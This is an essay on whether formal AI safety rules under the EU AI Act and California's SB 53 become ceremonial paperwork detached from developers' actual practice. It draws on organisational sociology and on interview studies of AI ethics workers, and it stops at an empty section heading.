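# Decoupling of Formal AI Safety Rules from Developer Practice

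## What decoupling means and which AI rules are at issue

Decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations, means a lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and its actual work, hidden behind an appearance of conformity. The term has become relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have started to write safety rules for AI developers, chiefly the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Those rules may change how companies build and test their systems, or they may change only what companies write down about that work.

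A Dutch court case about the ride-hailing company Uber illustrates decoupling on a small scale. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Uber used software to flag possible fraud by its drivers and deactivated the accounts of those it judged fraudulent. On paper, employees reviewed each case first. The law firm De Clercq reports in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention and dismissed the drivers' claim.

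In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Uber maintained that its Risk team in Cracow had investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case note, Uber did not show that this work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", and no example or count emerged of drivers the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block. Turner (2023), a lawyer who assisted the drivers, explains that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated. The ruling rested on Uber's lack of proof, and nobody had observed the Cracow team at work, which is typical of the evidence in this field.

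Companies are accused of "ethics washing" when they seem to promote an ethical image for the sake of reputation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a 2025 paper on product managers who work with generative AI, argues that ethics washing differs from a real commitment to ethics because the company fails to turn its principles into regular practice. Companies publish principles in both cases, so how long or impressive a policy is doesn't show whether it is decoupled from practice.

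### Two kinds of gap

The sociologists Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that most research had covered only policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out. They thought means–ends decoupling had become more common and more consequential. In this form, the organisation carries out the rule, sometimes at great expense, but the rule fails to achieve its purpose.

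AI companies offer examples of both. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a study of how technology companies handle their own ethical commitments, includes an interview that illustrates policy–practice decoupling. A director at a large company with a fairness team said he had never needed to consult it. He said that small teams could not audit every product and that launches had their own reviews and metrics. He also denied ever noticing a fairness problem near or after a launch, although academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

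One director's account may not represent the industry. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25; many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on legal advice. Only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so there is little evidence from the product side. The ethics workers did describe the same problem, however. They had no authority to require changes before a launch, and product teams often came to them after a model was already trained. All of this concerned voluntary commitments, so it is weak evidence of how the same companies would treat a statute.

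*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) provides the better example of means–ends decoupling. It draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States working on AI ethics at technology companies. They had often made their methods routine, and colleagues used the formal release steps, standard documentation and reusable technical tools they had introduced. Yet the paper still reports "significant decoupling between practices and changes in product direction". Ethics staff did not own the product, had trouble conveying harms that had not happened yet, and depended on the support of senior managers. They made the most progress when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality, while other concerns tended not to lead to changes.

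This evidence again comes from the staff's own reports. Even a company whose ethics process reliably changed its products could still have a means–ends problem, because those changes might not make the products safer. It is also hard to measure whether the end has been achieved. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues had recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, who asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer.

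The two kinds of gap are connected. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) reviewed 60 studies in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* and associate policy–practice decoupling with a lack of monitoring, evaluation and sanctions. When outside pressure rises, organisations put real effort into policies they had first adopted for show, and the gap tends to shift to one between what they do and what they were supposed to achieve. Stricter inspection could therefore end policy–practice decoupling but leave a regulator with means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell list three problems this second form causes: increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and resources drawn away from the organisation's core goals.

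### How to recognise a case

A case can be called policy–practice decoupling when the evidence shows that an organisation formally adopted a rule and displays conformity to it but did not change its practice. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation also adopted the rule and displays conformity, and its practice did change, but the harm or risk the rule targets did not.

Adoption and display are easy to establish, since companies publish both. Practice is harder to establish, because neither a policy document nor the existence of a committee is evidence of it. The evidence has to come from interviews, internal records, product tests, or a court that makes a company explain itself. In the Uber case, the drivers had the support of the GDPR and a judge, but the finding about practice still rested on an absence of proof.

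Open violation is the simplest of several situations that look like decoupling but are not. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when they appear. A company that was required to publish a framework and didn't would be breaking the law openly, without pretending to comply. Definitions vary, and Jabbouri and colleagues count policies that an organisation regularly violates as decoupled, whether or not it pretends to follow them. Including pretence in the definition is useful in practice because it separates breaches that a regulator has to investigate to find from those it can see from outside.

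In lawful avoidance, a company arranges its affairs so that a rule never applies to it. SB 53, for example, applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that stays below that threshold doesn't have to produce a framework under the law or pretend to have one. Avoidance can be bad for safety without being decoupling. It starts to become decoupling when a company advertises its compliance in the work the law covers as assurance about the rest of its work.

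Decoupling is hardest to distinguish from a transition, in which the company means to follow the rule and its practice is still catching up. In *Faking It or Muddling Through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without coordination across the whole, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or could emerge without being planned, so decoupling can occur even when managers are sincere.

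A transition differs from decoupling in that the company's practice changes over time. For example, the company may run tests that it did not run last year, or its safety team may have gained the power to stop a launch. Detecting such changes requires looking at the company at more than one point in time. The judgement also depends on the legal timetable. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for one group and 12 for another, so a company that has done nothing about those rules by December 2026 is neither breaking them nor decoupled from them.

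Legislators can also narrow or close a gap by weakening the rule to match practice. The AI Act originally obliged every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead requires them to take measures to support that understanding. Its stated reason is that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. Companies that had done little about the old duty may be much closer to complying with the new one without changing what they do.

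### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act is structured like European product safety law. It places duties on whoever puts a product on the market, and those duties increase with the risk.

Most of those duties fall on the provider, the party that develops an AI system or model (or has one developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses a system in its work. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The Act also applies to providers outside Europe that sell there. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes military uses. It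 also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The Act bans outright the uses at the top of its risk scale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

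High-risk systems are the tier below the bans. They involve the most paperwork under the Act, and the danger of box-ticking is easiest to see there. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use as dangerous to safety or rights, as it does for recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Most other systems have light transparency duties or none.

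Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker of the recruitment software will have to meet several requirements before selling it in Europe. It must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, and make sure the system is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The system must then pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. No public authority has to approve it first. Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the EU adopted the method of its older product laws instead of having authorities evaluate and authorise high-risk systems. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, signs a declaration of conformity, and puts the CE mark on the system, as makers of toys and kettles do on their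 products. Some products and some biometric systems need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body.

Requirements such as accuracy and robustness are too broad for an engineer to build to directly. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the technical detail. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Much of what the Act means in practice therefore depends on documents outside it. The standards were late, and Regulation 2026/1744 cites that delay, together with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements, as a reason compliance was more burdensome than expected.

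The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can be used for many tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter calls for a written safety framework from providers of the most capable models, much as SB 53 does.

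National market surveillance authorities, one or more in each member state, enforce the rules on most high-risk systems, while the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces those on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, welcomes this access but argues that providers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. If this is right, the Office could inspect a complete set of documents and still miss the most important judgements.

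### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and is far narrower than the AI Act. It covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these larger developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside assessors. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new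 version and its reasons, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards and asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Each company therefore writes the rules that the state holds it to, and could write a vague framework that is very easy to follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the design as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly, provided that public bodies verify what companies tell them. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar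 laws.

### From duty to box-ticking

Both laws have features that could reduce a duty to paperwork, such as delayed application. Before a duty applies, a company can announce policies and appoint committees, but no regulator can yet hold it to them.

Narrow definitions can have a similar effect by leaving the risky part of the work outside a rule that the company visibly follows elsewhere. The Omnibus is a possible example. An AI component now performs a "safety function" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Components meant solely for convenience or performance optimisation do not qualify. The change may be less drastic than it sounds, since the Act still covers components whose failure would endanger people, whatever the provider intended.

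Under self-assessment, the party with the most to gain from passing a check is the one that carries it out. When enforcement is weak, because penalties are low or there are too few inspectors, a company needs only to get its documents right. These are reasons to look for decoupling in particular places, but they don't show that it has happened.

People who study or write such rules disagree about what to expect. Some expect the rules to become ceremony, an idea that goes back to a 1977 theory by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies this idea to AI, proposing that regulatory pressure increases the number of visible governance structures without proportionately increasing control over the work. Others expect recoupling, in which a rule first adopted for show comes to govern the work because staff inside the company and critics outside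 it can use its text to hold managers to it. More pessimistic observers accept that companies will obey the rules but doubt that this will make AI safe, since nobody yet knows which tests and documents reduce the risk. The reasoning behind the Omnibus suggests a fourth view, that companies cannot follow rules that take effect before the standards and authorities they depend on are in place, so the rules must come later and be simpler.

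## The view that formal safety rules become ceremony

The expectation that safety rules will turn into ceremony rests on the claim that organisations have formal rules because the rules bring them legitimacy. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that an organisation with the structures society expects receives trust, money and protection, whether or not those structures improve its work. The paper used this to explain why formal structure kept growing. The usual explanation, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is that departments, job titles and written procedures exist because they coordinate work. Meyer and Rowan cast doubt on this by citing research that found organisations often broke their own rules, left decisions unimplemented and made their inspections too vague to control anything.

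Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind such structures "myths". A myth in their sense is a rule that treats a social purpose as a technical matter and prescribes how to pursue it. It need not be false, but people take it for granted without checking how it affects the work. In one of their examples, once laws, professions and public opinion recognise workplace safety as an issue, an organisation needs safety rules, a safety department and a safety programme. It also needs No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", because without them it risks a charge of negligence, and in the extreme case the state could close the building.

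Meyer and Rowan's Proposition 3 holds that organisations that build socially approved elements into their formal structure gain legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival. They also describe organisations that use econometric analyses which perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes. If a plan fails, managers can use the analysis to show investors that they followed prudent procedures. An AI developer could use a risk assessment in the same way after an accident.

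### From approved structures to decoupling

Approved structures often get in the way of efficient work. Because they rely on categories, a sick worker must see a doctor who uses accepted procedures, and whether the treatment works matters less. They are also general, while the work varies from case to case, so a government-mandated curriculum may not suit the students in a particular classroom. The rules also come from different sources and can contradict each other.

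Meyer and Rowan considered four ways to resolve the conflict between ceremonial rules and efficiency, and thought each was only a partial solution. An organisation could resist the ceremony and present itself as efficient, but it might not be able to document its efficiency and would give up an important source of support. It could follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outside relations, but staff and outsiders would soon notice that it could no longer manage its ordinary dealings. It could cynically admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, but that would destroy the legitimacy the structure provides. Or it could promise reform, but that places the valid structure in the future and makes the present one look illegitimate.

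According to Proposition 4, organisations instead decouple their formal structure from their activities, and the parts of the structure from each other. Managers leave the work to professionals. They make goals vague or replace a result with a category, as when hospitals count patients treated and try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes a ritual, and staff settle practical problems informally. As a result, organisations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but very different practices.

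This arrangement would collapse if people kept checking on each other. Meyer and Rowan thought it survives because everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly, which they called the "logic of confidence and good faith". People avoid looking into other units' work, stay discreet about what they see and overlook anomalies. Their Proposition 5 is that the more an organisation's structure comes from myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith, both to its own staff and to outsiders.

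Inspection threatens that confidence because it can uncover deviations and because inspecting at all implies that someone may not be competent or honest. Under Proposition 6, such organisations therefore try to minimise inspection by their own managers and by outsiders. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies cooperate by accepting credentials and ambiguous goals at face value, since this gives them a more stable and certain relationship with the organisation than inspection would. Meyer and Rowan observed that the US federal government had usually evaluated only programmes it did not fully control. AI regulators could be similarly tempted to avoid inspection, because finding that most companies' safety procedures were empty would also expose the failure of the regulators' own regime.

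### Does AI safety fit the theory?

Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a continuum and expected some to decouple more than others. At one end are producers that use well-understood techniques to make things buyers can judge, and they succeed by being efficient. At the other end are organisations such as schools and research units, whose output is hard to appraise and which depend on confidence to survive. They wrote that customers and governments can inspect every car, but that legal action can't discredit a high school graduate as easily.

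People outside an organization can sometimes see when its AI product falls short of its formal rules. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* recounts that New York City published an AI action plan in October 2023, with principles of accountability, fairness and transparency and a new officer to oversee them. By early 2024 the plan was under scrutiny because a chatbot that advised small-business owners on regulation tended to mislead them. The city had the approved structure but a poor product, and the gap soon became visible because people could compare the chatbot's answers with the actual regulations.

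Safety, like the quality of a graduate's education, is often hard to judge. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a precaution prevented, and a few years without one prove little if catastrophes are rare. Nor can anyone tell from a hiring system's output whether the person supervising it would have caught a bad recommendation. Security is easier to judge, since testers can attack a system and count how often they get in. If Meyer and Rowan are right, ceremony should therefore be more common in human oversight, general risk management and policies on catastrophic risk than in security or measurable accuracy.

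The conflict with efficiency is also unusually sharp for frontier AI companies, because a safety rule may require them to stop developing their main product. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument by the researcher Schuett that the high cost of pausing gives developers strong incentives to comply superficially. Schuett proposes an internal audit function to check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments.

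Outputs can also become easier or harder to judge. Meyer and Rowan thought American schools had moved from specific training with strict tests to vaguely defined services judged by certificates. AI safety could move in the opposite direction as testing improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private third-party auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims, so that the public need not rely on companies' own assessments. These audits would help only if the auditors looked more closely than the accrediting agencies in Meyer and Rowan's account.

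### How companies' procedures change what the law means

Meyer and Rowan treated law mostly as an outside pressure on organisations, although they noted that powerful firms such as carmakers also try to shape legal standards. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman centred her theory of legal endogeneity on that influence, arguing that the organisations a law regulates gradually come to determine what the law means. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) develops the argument from American civil rights law. Virtually all US companies now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior positions, and tend to earn less.

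The process begins with an ambiguous law. The civil rights statutes banned discrimination in employment but did not explicitly require employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Personnel managers, lawyers and other compliance professionals then worked out for employers what the law demanded. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes employment lawyers who reassured clients that the right structures would protect them from liability.

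Companies therefore created equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluation systems, which spread until they were standard. Many were symbolic, because companies often gave the new offices no real authority to change how managers treated people. Managers also reinterpreted the purpose of the law. They could count differences in dress style alongside race as "diversity", and treat racism as a personality conflict.

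In the last stage, employers' lawyers offer the structures in court as evidence of fair treatment. Judges, many of whom once led organisations or represented large ones, start to accept the existence of the structures as proof. Other employers learn from the resulting precedents that such structures work as a defence, so more employers adopt them. This process doesn't require anyone to plan it or act in bad faith.

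In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They searched a legal database and found more than 51,000 district and appeals court opinions under the relevant statutes, put them in date order and took every fiftieth, replacing any that did not decide the merits of a claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then recorded how each opinion treated 45 types of organisational structure. Krieger and colleagues later used the same data to study which side won.

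A judge counted as deferring only if the judge took a structure as a sign of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Judges who examined a structure even minimally were not counted, so the figures probably understate deference. One of the paper's examples is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case from 2000. The employer's policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects and still found for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do". By contrast, in a 1986 case against Mississippi Power & Light, the court checked how the company had applied its rule against employing relatives. The company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there, and the woman who sued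 won.

Deference became more common over the period. In the district courts, it appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it appeared in none before 1980 and in almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. Deference was also associated with losses for employees. The regression results imply that each structure a judge deferred to cut the odds of even a partial win by about two-thirds, after controls for the judge's politics, the type of claim and other factors. That effect is nearly as large as the effect of a structure the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved. The association between deference and employee losses was stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees somewhat more.

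A judge might decide for the employer first and cite the grievance procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't show whether this happened. But they repeated the analysis on 450 opinions in which employers asked for judgment without a trial and the law barred judges from drawing inferences against the employee. They found an equally strong association, which makes deliberate rationalisation less likely. A more important limit here is that the coders recorded whether judges looked at the structures, but had no independent measure of whether the employer had discriminated. So the study is good evidence that courts often failed to check, but evidence that the structures themselves were hollow has to come from research inside workplaces.

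Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the judges had to rule on things they could not observe. The second condition resembles Meyer and Rowan's condition about outputs, and both could easily recur with AI. For example, a rejected job applicant may have little money to fight a software company and be unable to see how it tested its product.

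### The same stages under the AI Act

*Let's Talk* (2019) extends Edelman's theory from employment law to financial regulation. It identifies three factors that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures and legal intermediaries. All three are present to some degree in the EU AI Act.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that the Act's abstract requirements, together with legal uncertainty, leave room for different groups to negotiate and contest what it requires. In *The AI Legal Specialist*, Fabiano (2026) describes professionals moving into AI compliance: data protection officers are extending their remit, privacy lawyers are repositioning themselves, and compliance officers are adding AI chapters to their existing manuals. Fabiano, an Italian lawyer, finds these responses inadequate and proposes a new legal profession for AI. The proposal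 may be sensible, but a new certified profession is also the kind of ready-made building block that Meyer and Rowan thought organisations adopt for legitimacy.

*Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) includes interviews with people in large organisations, some of whom mentioned compliance with the Act. One participant described lawyers going through the Act and writing criteria for application owners to answer, so that the company could classify each application as low, medium or high risk. Another said that high-risk uses require a lot of documentation and technical set-up. A third had little information on how anyone guaranteed compliance, and a fourth, whose organisation did look at AI risk, was not aware that it had considered the Act. These are brief remarks from a study about something else, made before the high-risk duties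 applied. They could reflect the early stages of ceremony, but they are equally consistent with companies making a sincere start on unfamiliar work.

Whether European courts and regulators defer to companies' formal procedures is still mostly speculation. The Uber litigation in Amsterdam offers a small precedent in each direction, since the first court accepted the company's account of its review procedure and a later court did not.

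Under American civil rights law, employers invented their own grievance procedures, and judges took decades to give them legal weight. The AI Act itself requires the procedures, and its presumption of conformity gives harmonised standards legal weight from the start. This could considerably shorten the process Edelman described. But inspectors under the Act have a specific list of duties to check, which American judges never had.

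### Evidence from inside AI companies

The most detailed account of decoupling in AI companies, by Ali and colleagues, describes the period before the AI Act became law. They did their fieldwork around 2022 and used Meyer and Rowan's theory to interpret it. Besides their interviews, they spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, but launch dates, which senior managers set to beat investors' expectations, left little time for ethics work. One former employee of a large company summed up the usual response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams also had numerical targets for revenue or user numbers, and promotions depended on them. An intern at a company that relied on user engagement had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more money than slowing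 it down. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships on which ethics work depended, and the intern's team had three bosses in three months. Another worker, who had started his company's AI ethics programme, left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a product, without any protection if he did.

Much of this matches the theory. The companies had delegated ethics to specialists and kept it apart from product work, and senior managers voiced support for it but gave it no authority to stop anything. But the organisations Meyer and Rowan describe protect themselves by avoiding measurement, whereas these companies measured nearly everything. Ethics lost out because the metrics did not capture its results. If the gap between rules and practice arises this way in AI companies, a regulator who only demands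 more metrics may further favour whatever work is easiest to count.

Ali and colleagues also reject the view that all of this was just "ethics washing". Some workers changed products, particularly when a team consulted them early or when they presented a fairness problem as a quality problem. One worker very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. As a result, practice varied with personalities and office politics, but it was not completely separate from policy.

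Horneber (2025) reviewed the wider research in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* and reached the compatible conclusion that both policy–practice and means–ends decoupling can explain why organisations implement responsible AI badly. Practitioners can drive new practices as "entrepreneurs" or inhibit them as "custodians". Because the review relies on existing studies, it shares their weaknesses and doesn't independently confirm what interview studies report.

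*Striving for Responsible AI* (Thuis and Levina, 2025) reports a three-year study inside a European telecommunications firm. The firm created a governance officer role and an ethical council, and it relied heavily on a technical platform for developing AI. People frequently adopted the platform in ways that differed from its intended use, even though a platform that engineers can work through ought to be harder to ignore than a policy document. A study of one firm can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that putting governance into software doesn't automatically close the gap between formal rules and practice.

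### Is ceremony harmful, and does legal force prevent it?

People who cite Meyer and Rowan against AI companies often sound more hostile to ceremony than Meyer and Rowan were. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well overall. They describe the confidence that ceremony produces as "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit to the facade also commit to making things work behind it. These people coordinate informally, often against the rules, and may do better than they would under strict inspection.

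This correction is fair, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a finding of decoupling. A developer whose safety committee has never delayed a launch might still employ engineers who fix dangerous faults on their own initiative. But informal repair is less reassuring for AI than for schools. It works when staff notice failures and get another chance, and the worst AI failures may allow neither. The public also can't see whether the informal work is happening, and safety law exists partly so that people don't have to trust that it is.

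The absence of fraud also makes enforcement harder. SB 53 bans materially false statements, but a company with a vague enough framework could truthfully say it follows that framework, and its managers could sincerely believe that doing so keeps people safe.

Rules can evidently become ceremony even when they have the force of law. Meyer and Rowan's theory expressly includes such rules, and Edelman's main case is a body of law that employees could and did enforce in court. Some people still doubt that evidence about voluntary ethics policies carries over to a statute with fines, and research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which Krieger and colleagues cite, partly supports them. It found that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, whereas agreements with goals and timetables, for which the government would hold the company to account, increased their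 numbers in management. The content of the duty and the accountability behind it seem to matter more than whether it is formally law.

Evidence about the AI Act itself is thin and mixed. Ros-Galvez studied seven firms that integrate AI for the EU market in the early phase of the Act's enforcement, and reported that their responses went beyond compliance. The firms saw the Act as a help to innovation as well as a constraint. Seven firms' accounts of their own conduct can't outweigh the theory, but they are a reason not to assume that every company will do the minimum. Kahdan, Hartwich and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Uncertain Waters*, observed more than 400 actors for over two years while the Act was still in preparation. They sorted firms' strategies into circumventing, complying, compromising and controlling, with practices that included relabelling and predefining. Ceremony is thus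 one option among several, and a company that helps to write the rule may have no need to pretend to follow it later.

### What the view predicts for the AI Act

The duties for listed high-risk uses now start in December 2027, as the compliance firm Ethisphere (2026) notes. On the ceremony view, companies will spend the time until then appointing AI officers, forming committees and buying document templates, while engineers go on building systems much as before. The postponement even removes a drawback of promising reform that Meyer and Rowan identified, which is that an organisation usually has to admit that its present arrangements are inadequate. A company can promise to be ready by the statutory date without admitting this.

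Once the duties apply, competing providers should produce very similar technical files, since they will draw on the same standards and advisers, but the testing behind those files should differ a great deal. Anyone with access to both the files and the test records could check this. The gap should be widest where results are hardest to see, which is likely to include human oversight. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that the Act borrows its vocabulary from psychology, for example when it asks overseers to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations. According to the paper, such wording lets a deployer satisfy a legal requirement by showing that the system behaves consistently, even without the mechanisms that keep it reliable, such as fixing which version is in use, monitoring for changes in the data and being able to return to an earlier version.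 This is a reading of the Act's text, and no study has yet observed deployers doing this.

Under this view, authorities would mostly check whether files are complete and rarely test the systems. Fines would then fall more on companies with missing documents than on companies with bad products, and courts would come to treat a documented risk process as a sign of due care. The prediction is weaker for security and measurable accuracy, because outsiders can test these and get a clear answer.

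The view could turn out to be wrong. General-purpose models offer the first good test, since the AI Office can already run its own evaluations of them. If it does so regularly, and providers delay or change models because of what it finds, Meyer and Rowan's expectation that outsiders avoid looking closely will have been wrong in the part of the industry with the most at stake. For high-risk systems, the equivalent evidence would be that a national authority received a complete and well-written file, tested the product anyway, and ordered it off the market.

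## The view that rules on paper can come to govern practice

Meyer and Rowan gave reasons why decoupling could last indefinitely, chiefly that everyone involved prefers not to look closely. Some later researchers have found policies that were adopted for show but later came to govern the work. Staff and critics can hold managers to the written rule, and the organisation often has to hire someone to administer it. If rules adopted for show often come to govern practice, poor compliance in the first years of an AI law is little evidence of how the law will turn out.

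### How one agency came to follow its own policy

András Tilcsik described such a case in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study of a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency came under outside pressure to adopt a formal budgeting procedure that would replace officials' discretion with set criteria. It adopted the procedure on paper, but officials who had made their careers under the old system opposed it and went on allocating money much as before.

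To keep up the appearance, however, the agency needed people who understood the procedure and could present it credibly to outsiders, so it recruited staff with suitable professional training. These newcomers believed in the procedure. As their share of the staff grew and the older officials lost influence, the agency began to budget as its policy described.

Edelman also gave compliance professionals a central role, but in her account they fit the law to the employer's existing habits. Hiring such people can lead to either outcome, depending largely on whether they believe in the rule and work close to the decisions it covers. The agency's new staff worked close to those decisions because budgeting was part of its ordinary business. An AI company could hire equally sincere people but put them in a department that product teams seldom consult.

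### Why firms under the same pressure respond differently

One public agency can't show how common this is, or why one organisation follows its policies while a similar one doesn't. Crilly and colleagues studied 17 multinationals to answer the second question. They put firms of similar size and industry into groups of two or three. Each group had at least one firm that carried out its social responsibility policies and one that mostly didn't. They then interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and unions.

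The firms hardly differed in their policies. All 17 mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published ethics codes and followed a voluntary reporting standard at least in part. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, which asks companies to pledge responsible conduct but doesn't certify that they keep the pledge. The exception, a technology firm, was among the best at implementation.

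To explain the difference, Crilly and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions that recurred among firms with the same result, and found two behind decoupling. In the first, "faking it", outsiders could not easily see what a firm did, and its managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. A mining company, an energy company and a food company fitted this pattern, and all three had put their social responsibility units in communications or corporate relations. The mining company's compliance executive wanted colleagues to take safety more seriously, but got few resources because the management team saw it as an unnecessary cost.

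In the second combination, "muddling through", outsiders disagreed about what the firm owed society, as did its managers, and headquarters left much of the implementation to regions or business units. There was no plan to deceive. Two technology firms and a chemicals firm fitted this pattern. A campaigner who had visited one firm's factories in China thought that even its head office lacked information about conditions there.

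Firms could also come to carry out their policies in two ways. In some firms, managers saw a business opportunity in doing so, especially where outsiders could not otherwise tell good firms from bad and were reluctant to trust any of them. One food company carried out its policies for this reason, although it could have hidden a failure to do so as easily as the food company that was only pretending. In other firms, managers agreed among themselves about their responsibilities even though outsiders did not, and a central group turned that agreement into common rules.

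A regulator needs different remedies for the two kinds of decoupling. Inspection would expose a company that is faking it, but a company that is muddling through may already know that its practice is uneven, and would gain more from a clear standard and someone with the authority to apply it everywhere. AI developers plausibly have both problems, since outsiders see little of their internal testing and disagree about what safety requires. Crilly and colleagues also warn that aggressive campaigning may lead managers to think only about reducing risk, obey the letter of the law and spend money on politics instead.

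Their evidence covers 17 firms at a single point in time, and the two patterns leave a good part of the observed decoupling unexplained. They say that establishing causes would require data over time or experiments. One bank in the sample may have been in transition. It adopted its policy in 2004, later than the others, and its record was still mediocre when they interviewed its managers, but later ratings suggested that it was improving.

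### Which structures changed outcomes

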